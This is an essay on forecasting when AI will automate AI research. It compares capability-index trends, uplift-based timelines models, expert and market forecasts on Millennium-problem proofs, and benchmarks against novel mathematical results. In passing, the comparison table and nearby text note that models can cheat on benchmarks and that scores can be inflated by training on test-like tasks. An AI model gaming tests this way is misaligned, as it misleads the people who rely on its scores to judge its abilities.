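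GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162, as Barry and Lee (2026) report in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138, or about four months of progress at the current rate, while Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is equal to less than two months of progress.

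If the best model's score kept rising by 14 points a year, it would reach about 180 in September 2027. But nobody knows whether a model with 180 points could run a research project, because the scale has no natural threshold. The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it includes. If companies train on tasks that resemble the tests, or if the answers leak into training data, scores rise more than the models' usefulness.

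The index may also share the theorems' bias toward results that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify, and calls for more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics. Hilton's argument about easy checking therefore applies to the benchmarks too. A benchmark trend and a famous theorem that both suggest fast progress are partly measuring the same thing, so a forecaster who treats them as independent evidence will be overconfident.

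Models can rank differently even across areas where results are easy to check. Astra set a record on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Software engineering is closer to AI research than mathematics is, so the model that best proves theorems isn't necessarily the best at improving AI models.

### Forecasts of automated coding

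The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses trends like these in its forecasts. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone falls short of automated research, since people could still choose the experiments and judge the results.

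The project's first model relied on METR's time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out a serious weakness in that model. One parameter, which controls whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

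In August 2026, the project's forecasters gave less weight to the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to the milestone. They prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

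Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, these take 21 months, which puts the milestone around May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months moves it up to November 2027, and one of seven months delays it to February 2029.

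The threshold is clearer for uplift than for the time horizon, but present uplift is much harder to measure. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average of 4. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help a lot were less likely to take part. With the other two estimates unchanged, a present uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029. The survey also suggests that uplift grew from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo used a slower growth rate, partly in deference to colleagues.

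Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizon, gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he chose the parameters for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing them. They also graded their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace it predicted. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

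Brendan Halstead was less certain. His result from the model was a 70% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030, which he cut to 60% to allow for factors the model leaves out. All three forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

### Did the theorems change the forecasts?

In April 2026, before any of the year's famous theorems, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, published after the unit-distance disproof and the attacks on HAWK and AES, shortened the forecasts only slightly. None of the update's three methods uses mathematical results as an input, so a theorem could affect the date only through the forecasters' general judgement. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by 24 November, four days after Alpöge's announcement.

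Ignoring the theorems may have been reasonable, because a measure of how much AI speeds up engineers is much closer to AI research than the theorems are. But the uplift model gives little information about research judgement, which could be the harder part to automate. Work by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast this judgement improves, and also influenced Halstead's estimate. In P-Zero's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in "research taste" on tasks with verifiable results. But on TASTE, where only expert opinion decides which proposal is better, nearly every model scored at chance. A forecast that relies on P-Zero's tasks may therefore give too early a date.

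### What forecasters expected in mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In August and September 2025, it asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The median expert gave 60% by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) and 20% by 2030 (Bazir, *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*). AI met the easy standard of "substantially assist" within about a year.

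Prediction sites did not forecast faster progress. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. That November, a forecast on Metaculus' *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* put the next solution in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus still put the solution to Riemann in the 2040s in July 2026, and around 2035 just before the proof. He adds that forecasters probably expected it somewhat earlier, since many don't update their numbers. In June, Manifold gave an AI proof or disproof before 2035 a 42% probability, according to CoinRithm.

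If the Metaculus questions were comparable, the forecast for the Riemann hypothesis moved about 24 years closer in one year. A forecast that keeps moving in the same direction suggests that forecasters are underreacting to news, since a good forecaster should be as likely to be surprised one way as the other. By the autumn, the direction of these revisions may have been more informative than the forecast dates.

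Mathematicians also had trouble forecasting AI progress. Williams reports that Tao recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In March 2025, Daniel Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. His three-to-one odds implied a probability of 25% or less that AI would manage it. In early 2026, before any of that year's headline results, he said he expected to lose.

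Claude did worse than the human forecasters. In a forecast that Peter Wildeford posted, Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being proved within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated", although the proof was already out.

A few people did better. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner the night before the announcement at which someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He said not to be sure of such things any more, because AI had already proved that the nontrivial zeros lie within a certain distance of the critical line (the October result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis). Partial results like this one can also serve as indicators, though most people who knew about it still didn't expect a full proof six weeks later. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann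 hypothesis fallen?*, calls Alpöge's announcement a huge surprise even after everything that had already happened in 2026.

### Scoring a 10% forecast

The most recent forecast looks the worst. Williams reports that superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% probability that "any additional Millennium problem" would be solved by the end of 2026. The word "additional" matters because many, including Quanta Magazine in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, already counted OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes result as the first.

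A common way to score a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. If the question resolves yes, the superforecasters score

(1 − 0.10)² = 0.81.

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If the question resolves no, the 10% forecast scores 0.01.

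Williams does not say how the question will be resolved. The answer is surely yes if a correct solution is enough, but it must be no if the Clay Mathematics Institute has to award a prize, because the institute's two years of scrutiny could not end in time. The prizes were still unclaimed on 3 December, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

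Small differences in a question's wording can make a bad forecast look good. In March 2026, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%, which now looks excellent because the proof came from Anthropic, not OpenAI. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, but it requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof meets neither condition, so that forecast could still be about right.

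One question can't show whether a forecaster is any good. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% should happen one time in ten, and this may have been one of those times. The other questions about AI and mathematics add less evidence than unrelated questions would, because the same burst of progress decided nearly all of them. At least one other group of forecasters was more optimistic. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, an older question that doesn't require AI to be involved, closed at 58% with 182 forecasters.

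A broader record suggests that superforecasters are too cautious about AI in particular. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. On the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But for the AI advances that happened, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. These averages cover only events that occurred, so anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would look accurate by this measure.

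### Did the benchmark trends do better?

The most direct way to compare people's forecasts with a benchmark trend is to ask them to forecast the benchmark itself. In April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, LEAP asked what it would be at the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

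If the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, so the panel's answer almost exactly matched the old trend. The faster trend would have given about 7.5 hours. Over the longer term, the panel was more cautious than either trend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028, but even the seven-month trend reaches it in September 2027.

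People who rely on trends have also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member describes making forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and finding them much too conservative within weeks. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Todd's own extrapolations of the trend to the end of 2026 were also too low. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, despite their obvious interest in optimism.

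Nobody could reliably convert a time horizon or an ECI score into the chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, so none of the trends predicted a theorem. FrontierMath Erdős, probably the most relevant benchmark, gave little indication that a proof was near. The best model solved 3% of its problems when the proof was less than three months away.

The best predictions about mathematics came from people who combined a trend with an argument. Hilton did so in forecasting vastly superhuman mathematics around 2030. L Rudolf L's scenario correctly had AI solving a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026. In 2025, a commenter under *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* offered to bet that superhuman AI mathematicians would exist by the end of 2026, with a probability of at least 50%. In hindsight, one can find somebody who predicted almost anything, so these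 successes also count for less. But they suggest that the panels erred by treating the solution of a Millennium problem as a rare historical event rather than as the next stage of a trend.

After the proof, at least one market may have overcorrected. Its probability that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

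### Comparing the two kinds of indicator

| | Benchmark trends | Novel results |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The index began to rise faster in 2024 | The first prominent theorem came in May 2026 |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak: companies can train for the test, and models cheat | Strong on correctness, weak on selection and human help |
| Frequency | New scores with most major models | Irregular, often in bursts |
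| Cost | High for long new tasks, then fairly low per model | From about $200 in tokens to at least $10 million |
| Link to AI research | Fairly close for software, weak for judgement | Indirect |
| Dependence on company disclosure | Low for released models, high for unreleased models and staff surveys | High: companies choose what to announce and whether to report failures |

The difference in timing is smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI noticed the change of pace only after building the index in late 2025. That was still about half a year before the unit-distance disproof. The upper cost in the table comes from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which Daily Baltic reports took about 10,000 agents 88 hours.

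Benchmarks are better than novel results for forecasting when research will be automated. They record the models' failures, so forecasters know how many tasks were attempted, and they provide enough scores to fit a curve. When an outsider runs the test, a company can't raise its score by leaving out the tasks its model failed. The main weakness of benchmarks is that they run out of sufficiently hard tasks just when forecasters need them most, as is happening with METR's, whereas mathematics will always have more open problems.

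Novel results are most useful for checking whether rising benchmark scores reflect real ability. After the attack on HAWK, there was much less reason to suspect that models were merely learning to pass tests, because no answer key existed. Novel results also show what models can do with large budgets and expert users, conditions that most benchmarks leave out.

Neither these indicators nor benchmark forecasts give outsiders a good view of unreleased models. METR studied Anthropic using both a benchmark index and inside access, and saw no clear bottleneck to continued fast progress over the next 12 months. But according to a summary by Globaia, METR also said that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

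### Naming a surprise in advance

A forecaster can combine benchmarks with novel results, without counting the same progress twice, by basing expectations on the benchmark trend and revising them only when a result departs from them. The forecaster has to write down beforehand which results would count as departures, because almost any theorem can be made to look surprising or inevitable after it is proved.

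A resolution of P versus NP would be a poor indicator of automated research, though it is the obvious candidate. Prices on one prediction market already imply a probability above 50% that it will be resolved before 2028. Its likelihood ratio might also be low, because a proof is easy to check whether or not AI can do research on AI.

A better candidate would be a new training method. An outsider would choose a recent method that the model has never seen, as Epoch AI did with SDPO, and give the model 3,000 GPU-hours and no hints. It would be surprising if a model matched the human method by the end of 2027 and described its experiments honestly. One success could be luck, so the forecaster should require success in two out of three such tests. Easy checking would not explain success, because 3,000 GPU-hours would allow only a few full experiments and the model would have to choose them well.

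If the best ECI score rises to about 180 by September 2027, as the trend implies, and models still get only 15% of the human gain on a fresh test, then the index measures something other than the ability to do AI research. Anyone extrapolating from it should then forecast a later date for automated research, even if the same models have proved many theorems.
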